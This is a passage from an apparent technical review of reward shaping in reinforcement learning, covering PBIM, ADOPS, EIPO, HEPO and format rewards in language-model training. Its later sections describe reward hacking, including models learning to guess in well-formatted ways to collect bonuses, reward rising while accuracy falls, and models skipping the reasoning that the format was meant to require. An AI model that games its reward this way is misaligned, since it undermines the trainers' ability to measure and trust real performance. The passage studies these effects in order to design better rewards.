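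The simplest schedules deduct each bonus, scaled up to offset discounting, after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 0, the deduction cancels the bonus immediately. A delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 leads to a deduction of about 1.11 ten steps later, so the deduction stays close to the original bonus however long the episode lasts.

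### DoorKey

Forbes and colleagues tested these methods in DoorKey, a maze on an 8 by 8 grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent sees at most a 7 by 7 area in front of it. Reaching the goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, and an episode stops after 640 steps. The bonus was α / n, where n counts the agent's visits in the current episode to a given position, with or without the key.

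Such a bonus can reward procrastination. An agent that could reach the goal on its next move may instead wait a step and collect a bonus for staying where it is. If it has already visited its square n times, waiting is better whenever

α / (n + 1) > 1 − γ

With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the bonus is always too small to make waiting better. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, waiting is better on each of the first three visits. The researchers chose three settings so that the bonus would change the best behaviour rarely, sometimes and often.

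They trained each agent with PPO for 10 million steps. The table gives the average number of steps per episode at the end of training, where lower is better. The figures in brackets show how many million training steps it took for performance to settle at that level.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 (2.95) | 634.8 (never) | 634.8 (never) |
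| Direct bonus | 37.3 (1.46) | 60.5 (2.88) | 62.0 (6.07) |
| PBIM, not normalised | 37.1 (2.29) | 635.9 (never) | 634.7 (never) |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 (1.67) | 51.8 (1.67) | 51.2 (1.26) |
| Repayment after 10 steps, not normalised | 37.4 (1.01) | 37.6 (1.17) | 37.6 (1.18) |
| Repayment after 10 steps, normalised | 36.8 (1.85) | 37.1 (1.50) | 38.0 (1.19) |

In the two harder settings, the agent without a bonus and the agent with unnormalised PBIM almost never reached the goal. PBIM leaves the optimal policies unchanged with or without normalisation, yet the agent with unnormalised PBIM learned nothing useful in 10 million steps.

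Where the bonus was most harmful, normalised PBIM settled about five times as fast as the direct bonus and took 51 steps per episode, 11 fewer than the direct bonus. But repayment after ten steps achieved about 38 in the same maze, so normalised PBIM's final policy was not optimal either. In the mildest setting, normalised PBIM was slower than the direct bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned that the bonuses cancel and began to ignore them before it had solved the maze.

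Repayment after ten steps worked well with or without normalisation, perhaps partly because the deductions were smaller. Repayment after a single step was less reliable. When neighbouring squares have similar bonuses, the bonus and the repayment nearly cancel, leaving a slight penalty for being in unfamiliar territory. In the middle setting, this version failed entirely without normalisation, but in the strongest setting it produced the shortest episodes, at 35.7 steps, after a slow start. Each result seems to come from one training run with 16 copies of the maze in parallel, so the order of close results could easily change with another run.

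### Cliff Walking

The second test examined whether repayment can protect an agent from a bonus it doesn't need. In Cliff Walking, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a small grid and has to reach the bottom right corner. The squares between them are a cliff. Falling gives a reward of −100 and ends the episode, reaching the goal gives 100, and every other move gives −1. The best route takes 13 moves, for a total reward of 88. Q-learning finds it easily without a bonus.

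To make an RND bonus hard to ignore, Forbes and colleagues multiplied it by 1,000 and trained RND's predictor so slowly that the bonus wouldn't fade during the experiment. In their first paper, which averaged ten runs of 4,000 episodes, neither the agent with plain RND nor the one with unnormalised PBIM learned to reach the goal. The agent with normalised PBIM matched the return of an agent with no bonus.

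The longer paper repeated the experiment with 5,000 episodes and a faster decline in random moves, and the agents differed less. The agent without a bonus found the best route in about 500 episodes, and the agents with normalised PBIM took about as long. The agent with plain RND learned to reach the goal this time, but only after about 4,000 episodes. Unnormalised PBIM was slower than the normalised version but much faster than plain RND. In final tests without random moves, only the agents with no bonus or with repayment after one step scored 88 in every run. The total failure in the first paper therefore depended partly on the training schedule, but the bonus delayed learning in both papers.

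Forbes and colleagues also tried a grid 50 squares long, where they expected exploration bonuses to be necessary. In the first paper, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than agents with no bonus, though none of the agents found a stable route. In the repeat, the agent with no bonus was among the best in the final tests, scoring about 48 out of a possible 49. These experiments show that repayment limits the harm of a bad bonus more convincingly than they show that it makes a good bonus more useful.

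### Potentials over the agent's whole history

The methods so far use the ordinary definition of a state and let the bonus for a given state change during training. Lidayan and colleagues instead enlarge the state to include the agent's entire history, meaning every observation, action and reward since training began. The weights of RND's predictor result from that history, so in the enlarged problem RND's bonus is again a proper reward function. The enlarged problem is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, because the agent starts out uncertain which environment it is in and learns as it goes.

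The potential is now a function of the history h, and the added term is

F = γΦ(history after the step) − Φ(history before the step)

A rule that picks actions from the whole history describes how the agent learns, including when it explores and when it stops. Lidayan and colleagues prove that both halves of the 1999 theorem carry over to such rules. A term of this form never changes which learning algorithm earns the most true reward on average over the possible environments, and any term without this form does change it in some problem. The first half holds because the terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the empty history, which is the same for every algorithm.

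That theorem suits meta-learning, in which one algorithm trains another to learn well. It gives less protection in ordinary training, where the designer wants a good policy for a single environment. The potential at the end of an episode depends on what the agent did in that episode, so the problem that Grześ solved for ordinary potentials recurs.

Their second theorem deals with this by requiring that the potential Φ stay below some limit and never fall during training. The amount by which Φ can still rise therefore shrinks toward zero. If Φ can't exceed 1 and has already reached 0.99, no policy can gain more than 0.01 from raising it further. So for any margin ε, after some point in training, a policy that maximises the shaped return comes within ε of the best true return.

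The maximum distance the car had reached in the Mountain Car experiment satisfies both conditions, and so does a count of the different levers an agent has tried. The theorem doesn't give the time when the protection begins, which could be after training ends. The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length, so the Mountain Car experiment needed an adjustment for episodes that finished early.

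Raw prediction error doesn't qualify because it fluctuates, rising when the agent turns to a noisy television and falling when it looks away. If that error were the potential, an agent could keep gaining indefinitely by ending every episode in front of the screen. The entropy of the agent's latest actions also fluctuates. Measures of everything learned so far are better candidates because they accumulate.

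Lidayan and colleagues show how to split curiosity into two safe parts. The first is an ordinary potential equal to a fixed model's error on the current state, which draws the agent towards unfamiliar places. The second is a history potential equal to the best accuracy the agent's predictive model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The designer may occasionally replace the fixed model and the examples, but only between episodes.

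The researchers tested this on a row of eight states with the only reward at the far end. Near the start, one action made the agent jump at random between two states, which served as the television. With a large enough weight on ordinary curiosity, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and earned almost no true reward. With the converted version, it found the reward sooner than with no bonus, on average over 20 runs. But the researchers wrote the fixed model's errors by hand and made them larger in the half of the row that contained the reward, so the potential pointed roughly toward the reward. The speed-up is therefore weaker evidence for the method than the fact that the agent didn't watch the television.

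### A bandit with two arms

The test of the first theorem used a gambling problem. An agent has ten pulls on a machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. It then faces a new machine with the arms assigned at random. The agent is a neural network with a memory. Its inputs are the last arm it pulled, the result and the number of pulls left. An outer algorithm adjusts the network over many machines so that it learns better within each set of ten pulls.

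Lidayan and colleagues measured regret, which is the expected reward lost by not pulling the better arm every time. Choosing at random has a regret of 4. Without a bonus, the outer algorithm at first produced agents that switched arms too much, and it corrected this slowly. To encourage agents to stay with an arm that had given a reward, the researchers therefore based a bonus on how many times the agent had pulled the first arm.

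When this count was used as a potential, regret fell faster over ten training runs than without it, and the outer algorithm still found the optimal strategy. The potential was set to zero after the tenth pull, following Grześ. When the same count was used as a direct bonus, agents stayed too long with their first winning arm and never reached the lowest regret.

The direct bonus does harm on machines where the worse arm pays out first. After one win and then two losses, the agent is nine times as likely to have the worse arm as the better one, so it should switch. But with the direct bonus, it gets the highest shaped return if it keeps pulling the same arm. The bonus was also large, since a count of five adds 5 to the reward while a win adds only 1. A smaller direct bonus might have done less harm, but the potential needed no such adjustment.

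### Does information expire with the episode?

Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM taking back all of the bonus at the end of each episode. They argue that if the bonus stands for the value of what the agent has learned, that value lasts beyond the episode. An agent that discovers where a key is hidden on its first attempt can use the knowledge on its second. A history potential lets the agent keep the credit, whereas PBIM cancels it just before the knowledge becomes useful. Their bandit experiment does reset the potential after ten pulls, but the machine changes at that point, so the agent can no longer use what it learned about the old one.

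The objection is fair about the value of exploration, but it doesn't affect PBIM's guarantee. PBIM removes the reward for learning, but the knowledge stays in the agent's network. It also works with almost any existing bonus, including ones that rise and fall, and it protects the optimal policy from the first episode. A designer who wants to preserve credit between episodes has to find a potential that is bounded, never falls and still measures something useful. That is easy when the potential is a count of levers, but for a robot with a camera it may be about as hard as designing a good novelty bonus.

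## What the guarantee says about an agent that is not fully trained

The invariance theorems are about optimal policies, and training usually stops before an agent has one. The guarantee still applies to such an agent if the shaping uses a fixed potential on states, because this shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, as Skalse and colleagues also note. A policy that is nearly best with shaping is therefore nearly best at the task. If one policy is 0.2 better than another at the task, it is also 0.2 better with shaping, however badly trained both are.

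Shaping can change which policy the agent has reached when training stops. In the DoorKey maze, unnormalised PBIM preserved the ranking of policies, but in two of the three settings the agent still almost never reached the goal. The theorems cover the ranking of policies but not whether training reaches a good one.

### How a harmless term changes the outcome

Algorithms such as PPO improve a policy through small changes and can get stuck at a local optimum. Shaping subtracts the same constant from every return, which neither creates nor removes local optima. A learner that could measure expected returns exactly would follow the same path with or without shaping. Real learners estimate returns from limited experience, and shaping changes which rewards they receive early and which they receive late. This affects what the agent tries next, and therefore which local optimum it reaches.

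Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the change can be as small as lowering the potential of every state except the end states by b / (1 − γ). This adds b to the reward at every step except the last, where it adds the amount needed to keep the ranking of policies the same.

The first test used Q-learning on a grid, with a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. The only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal. For each of three starting estimates (−1, 0 and 1), the agent learned the shortest route within 250,000 steps with only one shift. With the other shifts, the first updates tended to push the estimates for good and bad moves in the same direction, so the agent couldn't tell them apart without trying each many times.

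They used DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, to balance a pole on a cart. The agent learned faster than without shaping when b was zero or negative, but its performance stayed close to zero when b was positive. The likely reason is the timing of the rewards. If b is 1 and γ is 0.99, the shift lowers each potential by 100, so dropping the pole brings an extra 100 at once. Keeping the pole up brings the same 100 in small amounts over time, plus the task reward, so balancing is still better. But the agent discovers the immediate reward the first time it drops the pole, and learns only gradually what the smaller rewards add up to.

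Discounting can also make the shaping term penalize progress. The term is negative whenever the potential rises by less than (1 − γ) / γ times its current value. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 1, the agent loses reward for any improvement smaller than about 0.01. A robot that moves in tiny steps might receive a penalty for almost every good step. The penalties don't affect the ranking of policies, but a learner that relies mainly on immediate rewards may turn back.

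Errors in the value estimates matter more when the potential is large. In the earlier task with states A, B and G, going straight to G beats shuttling by 0.9. If A has a potential of 1,000, the two returns become −999.1 and −1,000. The difference is still 0.9, but an error of 0.1% in a network's estimate is now about 1, which can reverse the ranking.

If the potential changes during training, the network also has to fit values that keep changing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that the theorem for changing potentials doesn't address this problem. Many algorithms also store past moves and train on them repeatedly. If a programmer updates the potential of the state a stored move enters but not that of the state it leaves, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the correct form for that moment, but the agent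 then trains on a series of tasks with different shaping rewards.

Time limits can mislead the agent even when the designer follows Grześ's rule and sets the potential to zero at the cut-off. Müller and Kudenko repeated their grid experiment with a reward of −1 per step and a limit of 250 steps. The shift that suited this reward made the potentials strongly negative, so ending an attempt anywhere brought a large reward. In some runs the agent found the goal very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had run out of time. The agent's state included only its position, so it credited the square with a reward that the time limit had caused.

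### Montezuma's Revenge

PBIM and generalised reward matching both deduct the bonuses an agent has received, and both had worked in small mazes. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes and colleagues tested them in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent seldom finds any reward without a bonus. Every agent used PPO with an RND bonus, and the baseline was plain RND, run 20 times. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two methods were equally good. ADOPS and ADOPES are the researchers' own methods.

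| Method | Runs | Final game score compared with plain RND |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, normalised and not | 1 each | No game reward at all |
| Reward matching, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| Reward matching, not normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, but not significantly (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, no significant difference reported |
| ADOPES | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
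| ADOPES with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, no significant difference reported |

PBIM failed because its final correction was too large. To offset discounting over an episode of 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, PBIM multiplies the discounted total of the bonuses by 1 / 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 23,000. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, which makes the factor larger than 10¹⁹, and the researchers observed rewards of about that size. In the DoorKey maze, with γ = 0.995 and at most 640 steps, the factor never exceeded about 25.

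The huge correction satisfies the proof, but a neural network can't learn anything useful from it. Both PBIM agents almost immediately settled on standing still, so they never found any reward. Normalising the bonuses didn't help, probably because the correction multiplies even a small remainder by the same enormous factor. Each version was run only once, which would normally be weak evidence, but the failure was complete and simple arithmetic explains it.

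Reward matching can avoid such numbers by deducting each bonus after a short delay. Shorter delays did better in single runs, and the researchers chose a delay of one step for the full comparison. With a delay that short, the bonus and its deduction can nearly cancel, as in DoorKey, which leaves little encouragement to explore. A longer delay preserves more of the encouragement but makes the correction larger and harder to connect with the actions that caused it. In the small maze, a delay of ten steps was a good compromise. In Montezuma's Revenge, even the best delay tested did worse than plain RND.

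PIES gradually reduces its influence to zero instead of deducting anything. Behboudian and colleagues designed it for use with an expert's advice. Forbes and colleagues adapted it to Montezuma's Revenge by multiplying the RND bonus by a weight that fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first half of training.

The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the bonus approached zero and did not recover in the second half of training. By then they were training on the game reward alone, which was the correct objective, but they played worse than when the bonus had made the objective incorrect. The bonus evidently did more than help them find the first rewards. Fading it out early enough to leave time for further training may remove it while the agent still needs it.

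PIES starts well, and at that stage it is just RND with a smaller bonus, so the researchers suspect that the usual weight of 1 is too high. If so, plain RND at that weight is an easier baseline to beat.

### Changing a bonus only where it matters

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) leaves most bonuses unchanged. The agent separately estimates the game reward and the bonuses it can expect, both for its current policy and for each action. ADOPS changes a bonus when the bonus would reverse the comparison between an action and the current policy.

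Suppose the current policy can expect 10 in game reward and 5 in bonuses from some state, a total of 15. ADOPS handles three possible actions as follows:

| Action's expected game reward | Action's expected bonuses | Total | What ADOPS does | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.5 | 14.5 | Nothing | 14.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 17 | Subtracts slightly more than 2 | Just under 15 |
| 11 | 3 | 14 | Adds 1 | 15 |

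The first action is worse in the game and also has a lower total, so its bonus does no harm. The second is also worse in the game, but its bonuses would make it look better. The third would look worse even though it is better in the game.

ADOPS allows bonuses that PBIM and reward matching can't. For example, a bonus that gives the agent the game reward a second time doubles every return without changing any preference, so ADOPS would leave it unchanged if its estimates of the best returns were exact. The older methods would cancel it because they require the bonuses to add up to the same total whatever the agent does. ADOPS also works in tasks that never end.

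The basic version relies on its estimates from the start, when they are poor. The researchers therefore also tested ADOPES, which gives the agent the unaltered bonus at first and phases in the corrections during training. All three versions in the experiment beat PIES and reward matching by wide margins, and the version with half the bonus learned fastest. Only ADOPES with the full bonus was significantly better than plain RND (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence, since three versions were tested and only on one game. The experiment also did not include plain RND with a smaller bonus weight, so part of the gain may come from reducing an oversized bonus.

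The proof that ADOPS preserves the optimal policies makes two main assumptions. The first is that the true values of the current policy are available, though the researchers argue that the proof extends to learned estimates if the estimates' errors stay within a limit and the value learning converges. The second is that training settles only on stable policies, where no change to a single action in a single state would be clearly preferable. This second assumption is fairly mild, because in an ordinary task with exact values, a policy that no such change can improve is already optimal.

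Accurate value estimates are much harder to get in Montezuma's Revenge. An agent that has never been past the last two doors has no evidence of what lies behind them. It may rate saving a key as worse than spending it, although the level requires saving it. ADOPS would then cut any bonus large enough to make saving the key attractive, even though exploration bonuses are meant to encourage such attempts. This may be partly why phasing in the corrections worked best. The guarantee applies to an agent whose estimates are already good, but designers add bonuses mainly to help agents before they reach that point.

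ADOPS also lacks the 1999 theorem's guarantee for nearly optimal policies, so it guarantees less about an agent that is not fully trained. A fixed potential would preserve the difference of 1 in game reward between the second action and the current policy. In the experiment's settings, ADOPS leaves a difference of only 0.0000001, just enough to keep the worse action in second place. An agent can therefore come very close to the best shaped return and still lose a lot of game reward.

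### Letting the weight adjust itself

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, kept the bonus and automated the choice of its weight. Their method, extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), looks for the policy with the highest sum of task reward and bonus among those that earn as much task reward as possible. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its return as a stand-in. The main policy trains on

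(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

If the main policy earns less task reward than the second one, α rises and the bonus counts for relatively less. If the main policy earns more, α falls.

In a small example map, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends at a spot near the top, while dots appear in new random places along the bottom corridor in every episode. The dots stay novel, and the plain RND agent did worse than an agent with no bonus. EIPO did better than both over five runs. Its α fell during the first half-million steps, while the agent was exploring, and rose after about a million, once it had found the reward.

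Chen and colleagues then used the same settings in 61 Atari games. The probability of outscoring an agent with no bonus was 49% for plain RND and 65% for EIPO. EIPO also had a 59% probability of beating a version of RND whose bonus faded on a fixed schedule. In most games α rose over time, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell late in training and the score jumped. Under a fixed schedule, the bonus would have faded just when it was useful. In the games where RND beat no bonus, EIPO did about as well as the best version of RND. When the bonus was inverse dynamics curiosity, EIPO's gains were less consistent, so the method may need some tuning for each kind of bonus.

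Forbes and colleagues point out that the designer gives up the theorem in return. The stand-in equals the true maximum only if the second policy becomes optimal without a bonus, in which case the task didn't need one. When the second policy earns almost nothing, the main policy can satisfy the constraint while mostly pursuing bonuses. The constraint is therefore weakest on the tasks where designers most want a bonus. EIPO also has to train two policies and decide when to switch between them.

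### Harmless and useful

A term that can't change the best policy can only help during learning, for example by leading the agent to a reward sooner or past a poor local optimum. The invariance theorems don't cover this benefit, but Bahrpeyma's review describes some partial results that do. Laud and DeJong (2003) analysed shaping as a way to reduce the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, the learning time depends on the size of a critical region instead of the whole environment. Gupta and colleagues (2022) proved that certain shaped rewards reduce the experience needed by one novelty-based method. Both results depend on the particular bonus, and neither follows from its being potential-based.

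Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that designers should aim for improvement rather than invariance. They compared several methods on 29 simulated robot tasks with carefully engineered hand-written rewards. Agents trained on these rewards alone generally did better at the task than agents trained on the task reward alone. Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. EIPO did better than the task reward alone, but not better than the hand-written rewards.

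Lee and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice, because an agent can fail to learn even when the optimal policy is unchanged. They also used existing hand-written rewards as the potentials in the shaping formula. Those rewards can depend on the action, which the 1999 theorem doesn't allow, and they weren't designed to estimate how promising a state is. The humanoid experiment by Jeon and colleagues, which used potentials for posture and height, gave a much better result. So the comparison is mainly evidence against expecting a mechanically converted bonus to help.

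HEPO (heuristic-enhanced policy optimization) resembles EIPO, but it requires the main policy to earn at least as much task reward as a second policy trained only on the hand-written bonus. On robot tasks this is usually a higher standard than EIPO's, because robots learn so little from the task reward alone. HEPO had a 62% probability of beating the policy trained on the hand-written reward.

They also asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Two of the students got a sign wrong and rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. On a scale where 1 is the performance of ordinary training with the expert-written reward, ordinary training with the students' rewards scored 0.44, potential-based shaping 0 and HEPO 0.94. There is no proof that HEPO ever reaches an optimal policy.

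## Format and partial-credit rewards in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, often on questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes several responses to each question, and the program compares each final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. Training then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

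The simplest reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On hard problems this reward is sparse, because the model rarely answers correctly. The grading program also has to find the answer before checking it, so a correct answer in the wrong place may earn nothing. Many designers therefore use three reward levels, with the highest for a correct answer, a middle one for a wrong answer in the required format, and the lowest for everything else.

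The sizes of these rewards vary a lot. Example code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 for a correct answer, 0.3 for an answer that the program can find, and 0.2 for using the word "Step" or "Therefore", so a wrong answer can earn 0.5. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 that scores format and answer separately. The two scores add up to 3 for a correct answer in the right format, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −3 for a badly formatted response with no readable answer.

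Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* that only the differences between the reward levels matter. Adding 3 to each level gives 6, 2.5 and 0, which trains the model in the same way on average. The new numbers make it easier to see that a well-formatted wrong answer is rewarded, even though the original negative numbers look like a deterrent.

### Why a format bonus is never potential-based

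A response starts from the prompt, s₀, and ends as the finished text, sₙ. Over the whole response, potential-based shaping adds

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

For the guarantee to hold, Φ must be zero at sₙ. The shaping rewards then sum to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the prompt, so every response to that prompt gets the same total. A format bonus gives 0.2 to some responses and 0 to others, so no potential can produce it. The same is true of partial credit and any other bonus that differs between two finished responses to the same prompt.

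A designer could give well-formatted responses a final potential of 0.2. That would reproduce the bonus, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

A proper potential isn't much use here either, because it adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt. Many algorithms give each response a single score and subtract the average for that prompt, which cancels the added amount. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to separate steps within a response.

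### The best answer and the best available strategy

A format bonus can still leave the optimum unchanged. If the checking program reads only well-formatted answers, every answer it accepts is well formatted. With a format bonus of 0.2, a correct response earns 1.2 and a wrong one at most 0.2, so the best policy is to write the correct answer every time, with or without the bonus. The textbook's reward for "Therefore" does change the optimum slightly, because a correct answer is no longer optimal without that unnecessary word.

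However, training can only make some of a model's ways of responding more common than others. Suppose the model sometimes makes a real attempt at a set of hard problems and sometimes guesses quickly. Real attempts are long, and 40% of them end without an answer in the right place.

| | Correct | Well formatted | Average reward without a bonus | Average reward with a bonus of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
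| Real attempt | 2% | 60% | 0.02 | 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.14 |
| Quick guess | 0.5% | 100% | 0.005 | 0.005 + 0.2 = 0.205 |

Real attempts are four times as likely to be correct, but guesses earn more once the designer adds the bonus. For a format weight w, guesses earn more when 0.005 + w > 0.02 + 0.6w, or w > 0.0375. On easier problems, where attempts succeed 50% of the time and guesses 5%, w would have to exceed 1.125. A designer who tests a bonus of 0.2 on easy problems would therefore not discover that it rewards guessing on harder ones.

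Zhou and colleagues similarly conclude that a model tends to exploit the format reward on problems that are hard to solve but easy to format. They split the average training update into two parts. One part favours reasoning that leads to correct answers, and its multiplier is the extra reward for correctness times the probability of being correct. The other favours reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, and its multiplier is the extra reward for format times the probability of good format. For a model that makes only real attempts, the multipliers are 0.02 for correctness and 0.12 for format.

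The multipliers alone don't determine how much each reward affects training, because the format part shrinks to zero as the model learns to format every response. Zhou and colleagues also derive a correction that divides each reward by how often the model currently earns it. In the example, a correct answer would earn 1 / 0.02 = 50 and good format 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. But a 2% success rate is hard to estimate from a few responses, and the correction can't help when none of them is correct. Their experiments test a different training method, so only the derivation supports the correction.

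Another common safeguard is to keep the total format bonus below the reward for a correct answer. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives 0.375 for closing the reasoning section properly and 0.375 for writing something after it. To prevent reward hacking, the total of 0.75 is kept below the 1.0 for correctness. This ensures that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the model is choosing between strategies with uncertain results, and guessing can still earn more on average than attempting the problem. In the example above, a bonus of 0.75 gives attempts an average reward of 0.47 and guesses 0.755.

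### When a smaller weight doesn't help

The threshold of 0.0375 suggests an easy repair, which is to make the bonus tiny. This fails with one of the most widely used training algorithms, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

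If a group consists of eight wrong answers, four of them well formatted, a format bonus of 0.2 makes the average reward and the standard deviation both 0.1, so the formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. With a bonus of 0.01, the average and standard deviation are both 0.005, and the advantages are still +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

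The size of the format bonus matters only in groups that include a correct answer. Suppose one answer is correct and formatted, four are formatted but wrong, and three are unformatted and wrong. With a bonus of 0.2, their advantages are about 2.56, −0.13 and −0.67, respectively. With a bonus of 0.01, they are about 2.65, −0.37 and −0.40, so format makes little difference among the wrong answers.

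On hard problems, such groups are rare. If each group in the earlier example contains four attempts and four guesses, about 90% of groups have no correct answer. In those groups, the guesses score higher on average because they are always well formatted. Averaged over all groups, guesses get a higher advantage than attempts, however small the bonus is.

If the designer subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the bonus's weight matters again. The advantages in the all-wrong group become ±0.1 for a bonus of 0.2 and ±0.005 for a bonus of 0.01. A weight below 0.0375 favours real attempts, as the simple comparison predicts.

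The bonus can also lose its effect while its weight stays the same. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026), which uses a format weight of 0.2, notes that only terms that vary within a group affect its normalised advantages. Once every response is well formatted, the bonus adds the same amount to all of them and no longer affects the advantages. The model can then go on learning from correctness alone if it is still making real attempts. But if it has switched to guessing, about 96% of its groups of eight contain no correct answer, and it learns nothing from those groups.

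Designers can also reward format only when the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide based on training runs with one or a few processors, recommends giving partial credit when the reward stays at zero, and making the extra reward terms depend on correctness if the model starts to exploit them. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

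Giving the format bonus only to correct answers removes the incentive to guess, but it may also stop the bonus from teaching format. If the checker accepts only well-formatted answers, correct answers receive a reward of 1.2 and all others receive 0, which in GRPO is equivalent to having no bonus. The bonus teaches format only if the checker also recognises correct answers in other formats.

### When a format reward helps

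A format reward can increase the number of correct answers the checker accepts. Suppose a model solves 5% of problems but puts its answer in the required place only 20% of the time, whether or not the answer is right. The checker accepts 1% of its responses, so only about 8% of groups of eight responses contain a rewarded answer. If the model learns to format every response, that share rises to about 34%, which gives it far more to learn from even though it still solves only 5% of problems.

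The same effect can make test results misleading. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after RLVR training on mathematics, using multiple-choice tests in other subjects. The extractors, the programs that find the answer in a response, came from public code and mostly looked first for a boxed answer, a standard way to mark a final result in mathematics. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, the average gain was 22.5 percentage points with these extractors and 4.0 with one that also read answers stated in ordinary text.

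Lyu attributes 82% of the reported gain to format. The original models often wrote something like "The correct answer is B", and training taught them to put the B in a box. The estimate was 77% when other language models, rather than Lyu's extractor, read the responses. In one pair of original and trained models with 32 billion parameters, the original already boxed its answers when asked, and almost none of the gain came from format.

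If a model's answers are often correct but the extractor can't parse them, a more tolerant extractor may make a format bonus unnecessary, unless the format is itself part of the goal.

### A reward for format alone

Surprising evidence for format rewards comes from an experiment that did not reward correctness. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with a reward of 1 for every response that had something in the answer box, right or wrong. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, where its accuracy before training was 49.4%.

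| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the box | 13.8 |

On MATH-500, the format reward produced almost half the gain of the reward for correct answers. On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the gains were 10.3 and 15.3 points. But random rewards did better than the format reward on MATH-500, so these results aren't evidence that rewarding format teaches mathematics.

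Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on responses with code and 28.0% on those without. During training with the uninformative rewards, the share of responses containing code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute the increase to clipping, a limit on how much each update can change a response's probability. They show that clipping can strengthen habits that are already common, even when the reward carries no information.

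*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, describes two rival explanations for the gains. One is that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. The other is that stronger models improve under such rewards whatever their family, and that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the first explanation, proposing that this training makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

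The gains were much smaller on the 2025 AIME problems, which postdate the models' training data. Rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Uninformative rewards also barely improved Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. A designer who tests a format bonus only on a Qwen model and an old benchmark could therefore credit the bonus with gains that an uninformative reward would also produce.

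### Penalties for empty reasoning

Some models follow the required format without doing what the designer wanted the format to ensure. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) studied this with multiple-choice medical exam questions. The model had to put its reasoning in one marked section and the letter of its answer in another. Some responses simply stated the answer in the reasoning section, and others put the reasoning before that section.

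They trained two small models on 1,000 questions with this reward:

answer score − 0.5 × penalty for revealing the answer − 0.3 × penalty for text in the wrong place

The answer score was 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The first penalty applied when a program rated the reasoning section too similar in meaning to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The second applied when too many words came before the reasoning section. The table compares models trained with and without the penalties, tested on 200 questions of each kind.

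| Model and test | Accuracy without / with penalties | Format violations without / with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, questions like those in training | 34% / 40% | 23% / 5% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 19% / 19% | 45% / 20% |
| Llama, questions like those in training | 41% / 42% | 11% / 6% |
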